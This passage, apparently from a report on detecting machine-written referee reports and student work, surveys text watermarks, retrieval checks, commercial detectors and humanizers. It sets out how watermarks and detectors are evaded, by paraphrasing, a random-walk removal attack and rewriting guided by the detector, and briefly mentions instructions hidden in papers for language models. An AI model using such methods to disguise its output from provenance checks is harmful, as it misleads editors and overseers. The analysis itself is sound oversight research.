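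OpenAI has published figures for its new watermark, textGrain. The Chinese news article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026) explains the principle with a sentence about the weather that is equally likely to end in "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows the key can check whether a text favors the words that key makes more likely.

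At a 1% false-positive target, textGrain's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. Fan reports what happened to 400-token texts when OpenAI replaced words with synonyms:

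| Words replaced | Watermark found |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The drop is steep, but some of it is expected. If a check depended on a word and the three before it, replacing a quarter of the words at random would leave only 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the checks intact. A reviewer could do this by hand with a thesaurus, without using a humanizer. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a 2024 statement from OpenAI about an earlier watermark that it never released. OpenAI considered that watermark effective against local changes, including paraphrasing, but weaker against translation or rewording by another model.

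Researchers have also built watermarks for models whose weights anyone can download. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), one paraphrase by a modern open model reduced detection of two such watermarks to 25% and 32% at a 1% false-positive rate, and three rounds reduced it to 12% and 17%. A rewriter with access to the secret detector or key evaded detection almost every time by choosing the best of eight versions. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) ties its watermark to how a model routes tokens among its subnetworks. One paraphrase lowered detection to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, while the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts paraphrased in the same way. These schemes don't clearly withstand a full paraphrase better than the word-list watermarks of 2023 did, although paraphrasers have also improved since then.

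### Which models mark their text

Companies now use these methods mainly because of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for models already on the market.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on. The watermarks apply worldwide, including when customers use the models through cloud partners. OpenAI has been more hesitant, and its October 2026 *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and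 Codex text in the EU within weeks, but not by default elsewhere. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for some of those models in any country.

Google DeepMind has said since 2024 that SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and website. It is less clear whether SynthID also marks text that other companies' products get from Gemini. A developer who asked about this on Google's forum in 2026 (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*) had found no definitive statement. The French company Mistral published its own scheme on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at 0.1% false positives.

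Not every editor can run these tests. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organizations such as regulators, news media and educational institutions, and OpenAI approves researchers and expert organizations case by case. These restrictions keep shirkers from testing drafts against the detectors, but they also leave most overseers without access. An editor who has one company's detector still can't use it to check for text from another company's model.

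An editor who gets a positive result still doesn't know how much effort the reviewer made. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full mark, since Claude chose every word, while light proofreading leaves hardly any. A reviewer who wrote a careful report in Portuguese and had Claude translate it would therefore get the same result as one who never read the paper and had Claude write the report.

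### An impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions about the attacker. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text substantially worse. Better engineering might still make watermarks harder to remove.

The attacker needs a way to judge how well a text answers the prompt, and a way to make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. The attacker changes the marked text a little, keeps the change if the quality holds up, and repeats, which produces a random walk among good answers. The proof also assumes that this walk can spread through the good answers in a reasonable number of steps. After enough steps, the final text barely depends on the starting text or the key, so the tester flags it about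 as often as it flags unmarked text.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, and the model that edits the text can be weaker than the one that wrote it. The attack also doesn't require machine text to resemble human text, whereas the AUROC bound meaningfully limits detectors only when the two are similar. Zhang and colleagues also used the attack to remove three existing text watermarks with little loss of quality.

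One reply, from Sadasivan and colleagues, is that the attack preserves a text's quality but not its content, so the final text can differ in meaning from the original. This would matter to a politician who needs a particular speech, but probably not to a shirking reviewer who wants any acceptable report.

The assumption about judging quality is more doubtful for a reviewer. A reviewer who hasn't read the paper can't tell whether a small change has made a criticism false, and automatic judges can miss such errors too, so the walk may produce a report that reads well but is wrong. Cryptographers have proved that some watermarks can't be removed without ruining the text, but they make the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows less about good text than the marked model does. That assumption gets harder to defend as open models improve.

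The theorem also does not rule out weaker watermarks. Repeatedly changing a text and checking its quality takes time and computing power, and many people who paste in a chatbot's answer won't do either.

### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a check that needs no change to the model's writing. The provider stores every output. When an editor submits a report, the provider compares it with everything in the store and keeps the highest similarity:

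score = max over all stored outputs yᵢ of similarity(report, yᵢ)

If the score exceeds a threshold, the provider answers that its model produced the text. An exact copy always scores 1. A paraphrase scores lower, but to be useful it has to keep most of the meaning, and with it many of the names, numbers and technical terms, so it still resembles its original more than other texts do. A style detector has no original to compare with and can only check for general features of machine writing.

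In the first test, the stores held 3,000 answers to general questions from each model. After DIPPER's heaviest rewording of GPT-2 XL's answers, the search detected 97.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55.8% for the watermark. The search used BM25, a standard method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A method that compared only numerical representations of meaning detected 87.7%, so shared vocabulary evidently matters as well as meaning.

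A popular chatbot produces far more than 3,000 answers, so Krishna and colleagues also searched 15 million stored passages. They found 97.3% of the paraphrases of passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with one million stored passages. A human-written text is more likely to match something by accident in a larger store. If accidental matches were independent, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% would require the chance of a false match in each comparison to be about one in 1.5 billion for 15 million outputs, and one in 100 billion for a billion outputs. Longer texts help because they rarely match throughout by chance. The method found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and its performance levelled off at around 50 tokens.

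With retrieval, the AUROC bound still holds but barely limits detection. Once the provider holds a list of the model's actual outputs, machine text means text on that list, and its total variation distance from human writing is close to 1 however well the model writes. Krishna and colleagues less accurately present retrieval as a direct contradiction of the bound.

Repeated paraphrasing also makes stored outputs harder to find. Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 outputs and paraphrased them repeatedly with DIPPER. The search still found almost all of them after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. A real provider would have to search a far larger store, so its accuracy would presumably be lower.

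Searching stored outputs also has practical limits. Each provider can search only its own outputs, and nobody stores what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers. Keeping every conversation is also a privacy risk, since even yes-or-no answers reveal something about what is stored. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving access only to trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting the number of queries. Outsiders can't run the search themselves, as they can with an open style detector, because only the provider has the data. Storage is the smallest of these problems, since the same paper estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would fill about five terabytes a month.

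Retrieval can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, and the student's original now matches it. In their experiment this worked every time. An honest reviewer can cause the same match by asking a chatbot to polish a finished draft and then submitting it. Models also sometimes reproduce famous texts from their training data, so a store may contain the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues propose catching such cases by also searching the training data.

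### When the overseer runs the model

An overseer that runs its own model doesn't have to ask a provider for stored outputs. A journal, for example, might use its own model to write first-round reports and keep a complete log of the instructions, the files the model opened and every word it wrote. The journal then knows where each report came from, and paraphrasing can't change the record as long as the model can't edit the log.

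The log can also reveal some skipped work, such as when the model was supposed to read a twelve-page paper but opened only the abstract. But if it opened all twelve pages and then wrote a report that would suit almost any paper in the field, the log would show the same file accesses as for a careful review. Long intermediate notes don't prove the model did the work either, because it can fill them with restatements of the paper. To find out, the editor has to compare the report with the paper.

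## Audits of commercial humanizers and detectors

Researchers built most of the rewriters used in the laboratory experiments. A reviewer who wants to disguise a machine-written report is more likely to pay for a humanizer than build one, and an editor is more likely to pay for a detector. The companies that sell these products don't explain in detail how they work, so an outsider has to buy access, run texts of known origin through both products and count the errors.

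An August 2025 audit found that the detector Pangram made almost no errors, even on humanized text. But a year later, another audit found that Pangram missed nearly all the text rewritten by a different humanizer.

### What humanizers do to a text

Masrour and colleagues at Pangram surveyed 19 tools in a January 2025 paper. Companies sold 16 as humanizers, and the other three were paraphrasers, including DIPPER. Demand was evidently high, because two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT were humanizers. Some of the 19 tools were ordinary language models instructed to rewrite the user's text. Others mostly replaced words with synonyms.

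Masrour and colleagues read samples from each humanizer and sorted the tools into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness. The eight tools in the top tier kept the tone and level of the original. The four in the middle kept the message but lowered the quality of the writing. The seven at the bottom often produced nonsense, including invented citations and rows of question marks. GPT-4o then compared humanized samples with their originals. It preferred the humanized version only 26% of the time even for the top tier, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom.

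They did not rank the tools by how well they evaded detection. Pangram (2025) reports in a company blog post that its detector catches fluent humanized text more easily than garbled text. This would make it harder for a reviewer to hide low effort with a humanizer, because an editor can spot garbled text, such as a row of question marks, without a detector.

Other detectors did much worse on humanized text than Masrour and colleagues' own detector. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPTZero's detection rate on academic essays fell from 99.7% to 60.0%, and Binoculars' fell from 94.2% to 28.2%. GPTZero competes with Pangram, so independent tests are especially useful.

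### Two audits a year apart

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and an old open classifier. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

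At these thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre and flagged less than 1% of human texts. The thresholds were chosen on the test texts, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is. But Pangram also did well at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where it flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of each model's texts.

GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gave nearly all texts a score close to 0 or 1. An overseer who could tolerate only 0.5% false positives would have to set the threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing.

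Jabarian and Imas next put all the machine texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught every novel excerpt and résumé, and missed at most 5% in any other genre. Originality missed between 2% and 21%, depending on the genre and the model, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial interest in the companies they tested.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) started with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each by revising the abstract without the article, revising it with the full article for reference, and writing a new abstract from the article. Karr and colleagues labelled all three as machine text and ran them through Pangram and GPTZero, before and after the humanizer Undetectable AI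 rewrote them.

| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Human texts | 1,992 passages from six everyday genres, before 2020 | 642 research abstracts, 2013–15 and 2023–25 |
| Machine texts | New passages by four models | Revised and new abstracts by one model |
| Humanizer | StealthGPT | Undetectable AI, version 11 |
| Pangram version | May 2025 | 3.2 |
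| Threshold | Fitted to each genre | 0.5 |
| Missed by Pangram, before humanizing | 0–2% | 14–19% |
| Missed by Pangram, after humanizing | 0–5% | 97–99% |
| Missed by GPTZero, before humanizing | 0–7% | 38–44% |
| Missed by GPTZero, after humanizing | 26–77% | 96% |

GPTZero was vulnerable to humanizing in both audits, so the main disagreement is about Pangram.

### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from the labels. When Gemini had only revised the abstract, without seeing the article, Pangram missed 20–36% of the results before any humanizing, and GPTZero missed 51–62%. The final 96% includes these texts, even though they had already passed. But light revisions can't explain Pangram's drop on the fresh abstracts. It caught about 97% of them before humanizing, and the published totals imply that it caught at most about 7% afterwards.

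The threshold doesn't explain it either. Jabarian and Imas's fitted threshold for Pangram was only 0.002 on restaurant reviews, which would make humanized reviews easier to catch. But on novels it was almost 1, and Pangram still caught every humanized excerpt (assuming they kept the same thresholds after humanizing, which seems likely). In the later audit, Pangram's average score on humanized versions of the newer abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04. The few texts it flagged account for much of that average, so most of the others must have scored close to 0, and a moderately lower threshold would have caught few of them.

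GPTZero's fitted threshold was almost 1 for novels, blogs and résumés, so a humanized text in those genres that scored 0.95 would count as missed. This may have exaggerated GPTZero's losses in the earlier audit.

Scientific abstracts are probably harder to classify than novels. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on passages of about 500 words, without humanizers. When models wrote from a simple request, the detectors missed at most two of 297 passages. When models imitated an author from five writing samples, the detectors missed 1–5% of the fiction but 24–29% of the scientific writing. The abstracts were also much shorter than the novel excerpts, and Jabarian and Imas found more errors on short texts. But Pangram recognized nearly all the fresh abstracts before humanizing, so genre and length can't fully explain the difference.

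The difference in humanizers is the most likely main cause. Masrour and colleagues had placed StealthGPT in their top tier and trained their detector on text from that tier. They left out the lower tiers to limit false positives. Undetectable AI was in the bottom tier, and they described its output as poorly written and at an elementary-school level. If Pangram trained its commercial detector in a similar way, its training data included text from StealthGPT, which Jabarian and Imas used in their test, but not from Undetectable AI, which Karr and colleagues used.

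Even so, lack of training can't explain such a large drop. In August 2025, Pangram reported catching 95.6% of StealthGPT's output, in line with Jabarian and Imas, and 90.3% of Undetectable AI's. The rate for Undetectable AI was the lowest among the 20 tools Pangram listed, but far above the 1–4% in Karr and colleagues' audit. Either the humanizer improved, or the new version of Pangram was worse at recognizing its output, or the humanizer works much better on abstracts than on the texts in Pangram's benchmark.

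In a public leaderboard from October 2026, Wang and colleagues report that seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average human-likeness score of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of the 11 humanizers listed. The source texts were essays, blog posts, emails and similar pieces rather than research abstracts, and the tool's settings may also have differed. Either could explain the discrepancy with the earlier results. To separate these causes, someone would have to run both humanizers on both kinds of text and score all the output with one version of Pangram.

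### Whether the facts survive

A reviewer who uses a humanizer to evade a detector still needs the report to describe the paper accurately. Karr and colleagues did not check whether humanizing preserved the meaning of the abstracts. Public leaderboards compare the overall meaning of two texts using numerical representations, which hardly change when a single number in the text does. A report could therefore score well even if humanizing changed the sample size from 40 to 400.

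Wang and colleagues checked such details directly in November 2026. The leaderboard had 33 machine-written source texts and published each of the 11 humanizers' rewrites of them. They wrote a program that extracted three kinds of detail from each source: numbers and dates, names of people and organizations, and quoted passages of at least three words. The program then looked for these details in the rewrites. Numbers could appear in another form, such as 1,900 million for 1.9 billion, but quotations had to match word for word.

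Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such detail. Depending on the humanizer, 35% to 65% of those 20 documents had at least one of these details changed or dropped. In the September round, which used different source texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

The humanizers preserved quotations least often, and none kept more than four of the sources' 15 intact. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others included suggested lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording those doesn't make a text false. The humanizers altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of documents, and ten of the 11 did so in at least 20%. For a referee report, this measure is more useful than one that includes quotations, since a wrong number can turn a valid criticism into a false one.

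With only 20 documents per humanizer, these percentages are rough. The 95% interval is 18% to 57% for the lowest rate (35%) and 43% to 82% for the highest (65%). The intervals overlap, so the data don't support a firm ranking of the tools.

Humanizers that change more of a text might evade detectors better but damage more facts. Across the leaderboard's 11 tools, the rank correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would be no relationship. Average human-likeness scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. The highest-scoring tool altered details in 65% of documents, but even the lowest-scoring tool altered them in 55%.

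Wang and colleagues decided in advance to accept a trade-off only if the correlation was −0.5 or lower and its 95% interval excluded zero. The interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so they found no reliable trade-off. The estimate still points towards one, but 11 tools are too few to confirm it or rule it out. The interval also reflects only variation between source texts, so it doesn't show how much the result might differ with another set of humanizers. In the laboratory, detector-guided rewriting often did lose some of the original meaning.

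An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters preserved details better than the commercial tools, but it worked on different texts, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Wang and colleagues ran four released versions of it on machine-written drafts based on US government prose. All four kept at least 97% of the numbers and names, but they altered at least one detail in 12–19% of the passages that contained any. Quotations were again the exception. The humanizer reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, most of which were statements by named people, although its instructions required it to preserve them.

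No human checked whether the program had identified the changes correctly. The AI assistant that wrote the program was the first annotator, which probably made the results look too good. A second AI system examined 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the program's 31 flags, so roughly one in six may be wrong. Two of the five disputed flags were for exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years".

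The program also misses some errors. One rewrite changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program did not count this as a change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the rewrite. Its results measure whether particular details survived, which is only one part of accuracy.

### General models as detectors

Wang and colleagues also used the government texts to test detection fairly. Each passage had a human original, a machine draft and humanized versions, all with the same content, so a detector couldn't use the topic to tell them apart. The test compared Jev, the general decision model, with four dedicated detectors.

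| Detector | AUROC on humanized text | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.864 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.688 | 20% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.661 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.654 | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.650 | 5% |

Jev did clearly better, but the detection rates in the table depend on thresholds that Wang and colleagues set using the test texts. At the more natural threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 80% of the humanized passages as AI-written, but also 24% of the human originals.

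Karr and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GPT-5 Nano as an LLM judge. It still caught 70–80% of the machine-labelled abstracts after humanizing, while Pangram and GPTZero caught almost none. But it also flagged 47% of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15, so much of its apparent resistance to humanizing came from its high false-positive rate. Jev's AUROC shows that it can do better, but an editor would still need to set its threshold carefully.

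Jev's advantage may also be specific to government prose and the open humanizer. In a pilot that included commercial humanizers' output, Jev's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for Binoculars and 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT. But the pilot had only 30 texts, and its human texts came from a different genre. Wang and colleagues tested no commercial detector on the government texts, so they can't tell whether Jev would beat Pangram.

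### Flags on honest writers

Karr and colleagues' revised abstracts can represent a common situation, in which a researcher writes an abstract and has a model improve the English. When Gemini revised only the abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Each detector flagged fewer than 4% of the abstracts after they were humanized. An author who openly uses a model for polishing may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has a model write everything and then pays for a humanizer.

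The model chose some of the words in the polished abstracts, so flags on them are not ordinary false positives. As with polished peer reviews, the flags are wrongful only if the rules allow polishing. Karr and colleagues warn against treating the 80% and the 96% as two error rates from one test, because the two calculations label the same revised abstracts in opposite ways. They also asked Gemini for better and more human-like prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

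Saha and colleagues reported a figure of only 3.1% for Pangram on polished peer reviews. Karr and colleagues used different texts and editing, and they also counted every score of 0.5 or more, while Saha and colleagues counted only the plain "AI" label. Since version 3.0, Pangram has had separate categories for light and moderate AI assistance. An overseer who reduces these categories to a yes or no can turn a correct finding of assistance into an accusation of cheating.

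Neither detector flagged any of the 306 untouched abstracts from 2013–15, which is consistent with a false-positive rate between zero and about 1%. Of the untouched abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of their authors may have used a language model, so the number of mistaken flags is unknown.

Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so scholarly vocabulary alone evidently isn't enough to trigger a flag. Running the recent untouched abstracts through the humanizer lowered Pangram's flag rate from 14.9% to 3.3%, so even honest authors have a reason to buy a humanizer.

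Detectors may be especially likely to mistake non-native writers' work for machine text. In the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, one of the seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of the English-test essays by Chinese students, according to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, also describes a test of the cause. The detectors flagged fewer of the test essays as machine-written after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. The detectors were apparently responding to plain vocabulary.

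These detectors dated from early 2023, and the two groups of essays also differed in topic and writers' ages. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided those differences by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, obtained from an editing company, before and after a native speaker edited them. On manuscripts from 2018–2022, the false-positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple score based on word ranks.

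The same human editing could make a detector more or less likely to mistake an author's work for machine text, depending on the detector. Polishing the English in academic manuscripts raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of the classifier MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%. More heavily edited manuscripts tended to show larger changes in score.

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers, so their results don't measure bias against non-native writers. A detector that flags every manuscript has a badly chosen threshold, but it may flag native writers just as often. They also didn't test any commercial detectors, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company. The newer evidence confirms that style affects false positives, but it doesn't show how often Pangram or GPTZero now wrongly flags non-native writers.

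Autistic writers may be at risk too. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words and dropped shorter ones, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, the detector is old, and posting in a forum only roughly indicates who is autistic. Some posts may also have been machine-written.

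Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures are self-reported, and some of the accusations may have come from a teacher's suspicion rather than a detector.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, tested several detectors on human writing. Some recognized all of it and others got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A false flag can lose an author a contract or damage their reputation, so the article recommends that publishers disclose their methods and let authors respond. A detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on human writing, and the article notes that a detector can do well on such a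 test simply because its developers set it to avoid false positives.

The harm from a detector's false positives depends on how people use the results. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth finds Pangram's studies of newspapers and peer reviews credible as population estimates, but he objects when the company's CEO and a study's lead author publish a table that puts "AI-generated" beside individual names. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles, those errors add less than one percentage point to an estimate that 20% of all articles are machine-written, but a table of names would falsely label the writer of each wrongly flagged article.

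### One version in one month

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram as it was in May 2025. Karr and colleagues used version 3.2, Epoch AI used version 3.3.2, and Dhingra and Pruthi used version 4 in their experiments with an AI agent. Companies can change a detector without telling anyone, and humanizers change too. Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date and recommended repeated audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

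An audit can disprove the general claim that a detector withstands humanizers by finding one that evades it. A result in the detector's favor is harder to generalize because it covers only the humanizers, texts and versions tested, and the next update to the detector or a humanizer may change the outcome. An editor who reads in December 2026 that Pangram withstood StealthGPT in 2025 knows little about how well Pangram's version 4 would detect that month's humanized reports.

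An editor could keep a fixed set of old reports, including some that honest reviewers had polished with a model, and run the detector on them after each update. This would give a reasonable estimate of how many honest reviewers the current version flags. Estimating how many shirkers get through is harder, because the editor would also need fresh output from the humanizers shirkers are currently using.

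## Observation in schools, peer review and paid online work

The audits of commercial detectors used texts of known origin, so the auditors could count every error. A university or conference that runs a detector on real submissions doesn't know which ones were machine-written, and people who have broken the rules rarely admit it. Some researchers have addressed this by secretly submitting their own machine-written answers in real exams, or by hiding in papers instructions that only a language model would follow. Most other evidence comes from surveys and counts of detector flags, and rewording can badly distort those counts.

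### Machine-written answers in real exams

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues entered GPT-4's answers in five take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). With the university's permission, they used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 sets of answers alongside 1,134 from real students. Some exams asked for four short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The team deleted reference lists and formatted the essays but otherwise left GPT-4's text unchanged. The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students, none of whom knew about the study.

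The markers raised concerns about four of the 63 submissions, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those four cases. All four were among the 46 short-answer submissions. The markers flagged none of the 17 essays, even though the essay system compared every submission with a large database of other sources. GPT-4's answers also scored just over five percentage points higher than the students' on average, or half a British degree class. The exception was a final-year exam, where GPT-4 scored towards the lower end, but the team had entered only three essays in it.

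The markers' 6% detection rate is hard to compare with a detector's. The exam software had no AI detector, and markers had to be suspicious enough to report possible misconduct. The results also don't include how often markers flagged real students' work. If they reported 6% of honest answers too, their four correct flags would be no better than chance. But a student at Reading in 2023 had little need to reword anything. Scarfe and colleagues think even 6% overstates the share of real cheats that markers would catch, since a real student would probably have edited the text.

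### Readers who know what to look for

Some readers do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often use language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 nonfiction articles was written by a human or a machine. The five readers' majority vote was wrong about only one article, according to *Beyond Detection* (2026). They stayed accurate on paraphrased and humanized articles, and also recognized articles written by o1-pro, which OpenAI had just released. They noticed typical machine vocabulary and also judged clarity, originality and formality, which automatic detectors have trouble assessing.

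Voting accounts for some of this accuracy. If each reader were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the five would be wrong about 0.9% of the articles, or two or three in 300. An editor usually has one reader for a report, and that reader may never have used a chatbot for writing. The task was also easier than marking exams, since Russell's readers only had to choose a label. At Reading, about one submission in twenty came from the researchers' accounts, and a marker who suspected one had to report a student.

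### What students report

The evidence on how many students use humanizers is indirect. The closest survey question is in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which polled 1,054 UK undergraduates in December 2025. It found that 17% said they had generated text for assessed work with AI and then edited it with a digital tool, which could have been a humanizer or a grammar checker. It also found that 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. About 15% considered this acceptable, so some of the students who did it may have felt no need to hide it.

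Web traffic suggests heavy demand for humanizers. According to Ground News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*, 43 humanizers drew 33.9 million visits in one month. Undetectable AI, the humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested, advertised more than 22 million users in March 2026. Neither number measures how many students use humanizers, because one person may visit a site dozens of times, many users have no connection to universities, and a company that sells a humanizer has an incentive to overstate its user count.

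Students may also use humanizers for reasons other than avoiding work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* describes a survey of 2,373 students in which 52% named being falsely accused of cheating as a source of stress. Some may humanize honest essays as a precaution. Other students rewrite a chatbot's answer because they think handing in the raw text would be wrong. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* quotes Gow and colleagues, who surveyed UK students and concluded that most AI users are honest most of the time and "are trying to avoid submitting direct GenAI outputs". An overseer who sees only the finished essay can't tell this kind of rewriting from an attempt to evade a detector.

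Surveys rely on students admitting what they did, so universities also look at detector counts. Turnitin (2026), whose software many universities use to check essays, reported that about 15% of essays since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. The two figures come from different versions of the detector, so some of the rise may reflect better detection. A later Turnitin report put the share at 19.4% in US higher education, 10.2% in Australia and 9.8% in the UK, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin*.

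Turnitin's British count of 9.8% is higher than the British survey would suggest. If 12% of students have *ever* pasted AI text into assessed work, the share of essays that consist of pasted text should be well below 12%. The count therefore probably includes essays that students edited, or else students under-report. Chopra (2026) reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that some US universities are turning away from detectors altogether.

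### How rewording biases a count

Suppose a journal has 1,000 referee reports, of which a model wrote 300, and the reviewers had half of those reworded. The journal's detector catches 80% of plain machine text and 4% of reworded text, and wrongly flags 1% of human text. The 4% is about what Karr and colleagues found for GPTZero on humanized abstracts.

| Kind of report | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
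|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, plain | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| Machine-written, reworded | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| Human | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | 13.3% | 133 |

The editor knows that a detector misses some machine text and flags some human text, and corrects for both. If π is the true share of machine-written reports, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the detector should flag a share of π·d + (1 − π)·f. Solving for π gives the usual correction:

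estimated share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

With the published detection rate of 80%, the estimated share of machine-written reports is (0.133 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 16%. The true share is 30%. The estimate is too low because the detector caught only 126 of the 300 machine-written reports, a detection rate of 42%. With that rate, the formula gives exactly 30%. To work out the actual rate, the editor would have to know how many reviewers reworded their reports, which those reviewers are trying to hide.

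Rewording can make model use appear to fall when it is rising. Suppose that a year later a model writes 400 of the 1,000 reports and reviewers reword four fifths of those 400. The detector now flags about 83 reports, and the corrected estimate falls from 16% to 9% while the true share rises from 30% to 40%. An editor who had warned reviewers against using models might wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

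Polishing, by contrast, raises the count. If 200 of the 700 human reports in the first year had a model's help with the English, and the detector flagged 60% of those, it would flag 251 reports in all, giving an estimate of 31%. That is almost exactly right, but half of the flagged reports would be by reviewers who did the work. The editor can therefore learn little from a plausible total about whether individual flags are correct.

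### Estimates for peer review

Most field counts of AI-assisted text come from computer science conferences, partly because some of them publish their reviews. Latona and colleagues used GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with AI assistance. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that these reviews often gave higher scores than the human ones. In November 2025, Pangram ran its own detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and labelled 21% as fully AI-generated.

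In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues treated all the reviews at a conference as a mixture of human and machine text and estimated the proportions from how often certain words appeared, without judging individual reviews. They estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer authors' replies. These two patterns are indirect evidence of low effort, which a count of machine-written reviews alone doesn't provide.

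These numbers don't form a trend, because Latona and colleagues counted reviews with any AI assistance, Pangram counted reviews without a human author, and Liang and colleagues estimated a share of the text. Paraphrasing would probably lower all of them, since it also replaces the words that Liang and colleagues relied on.

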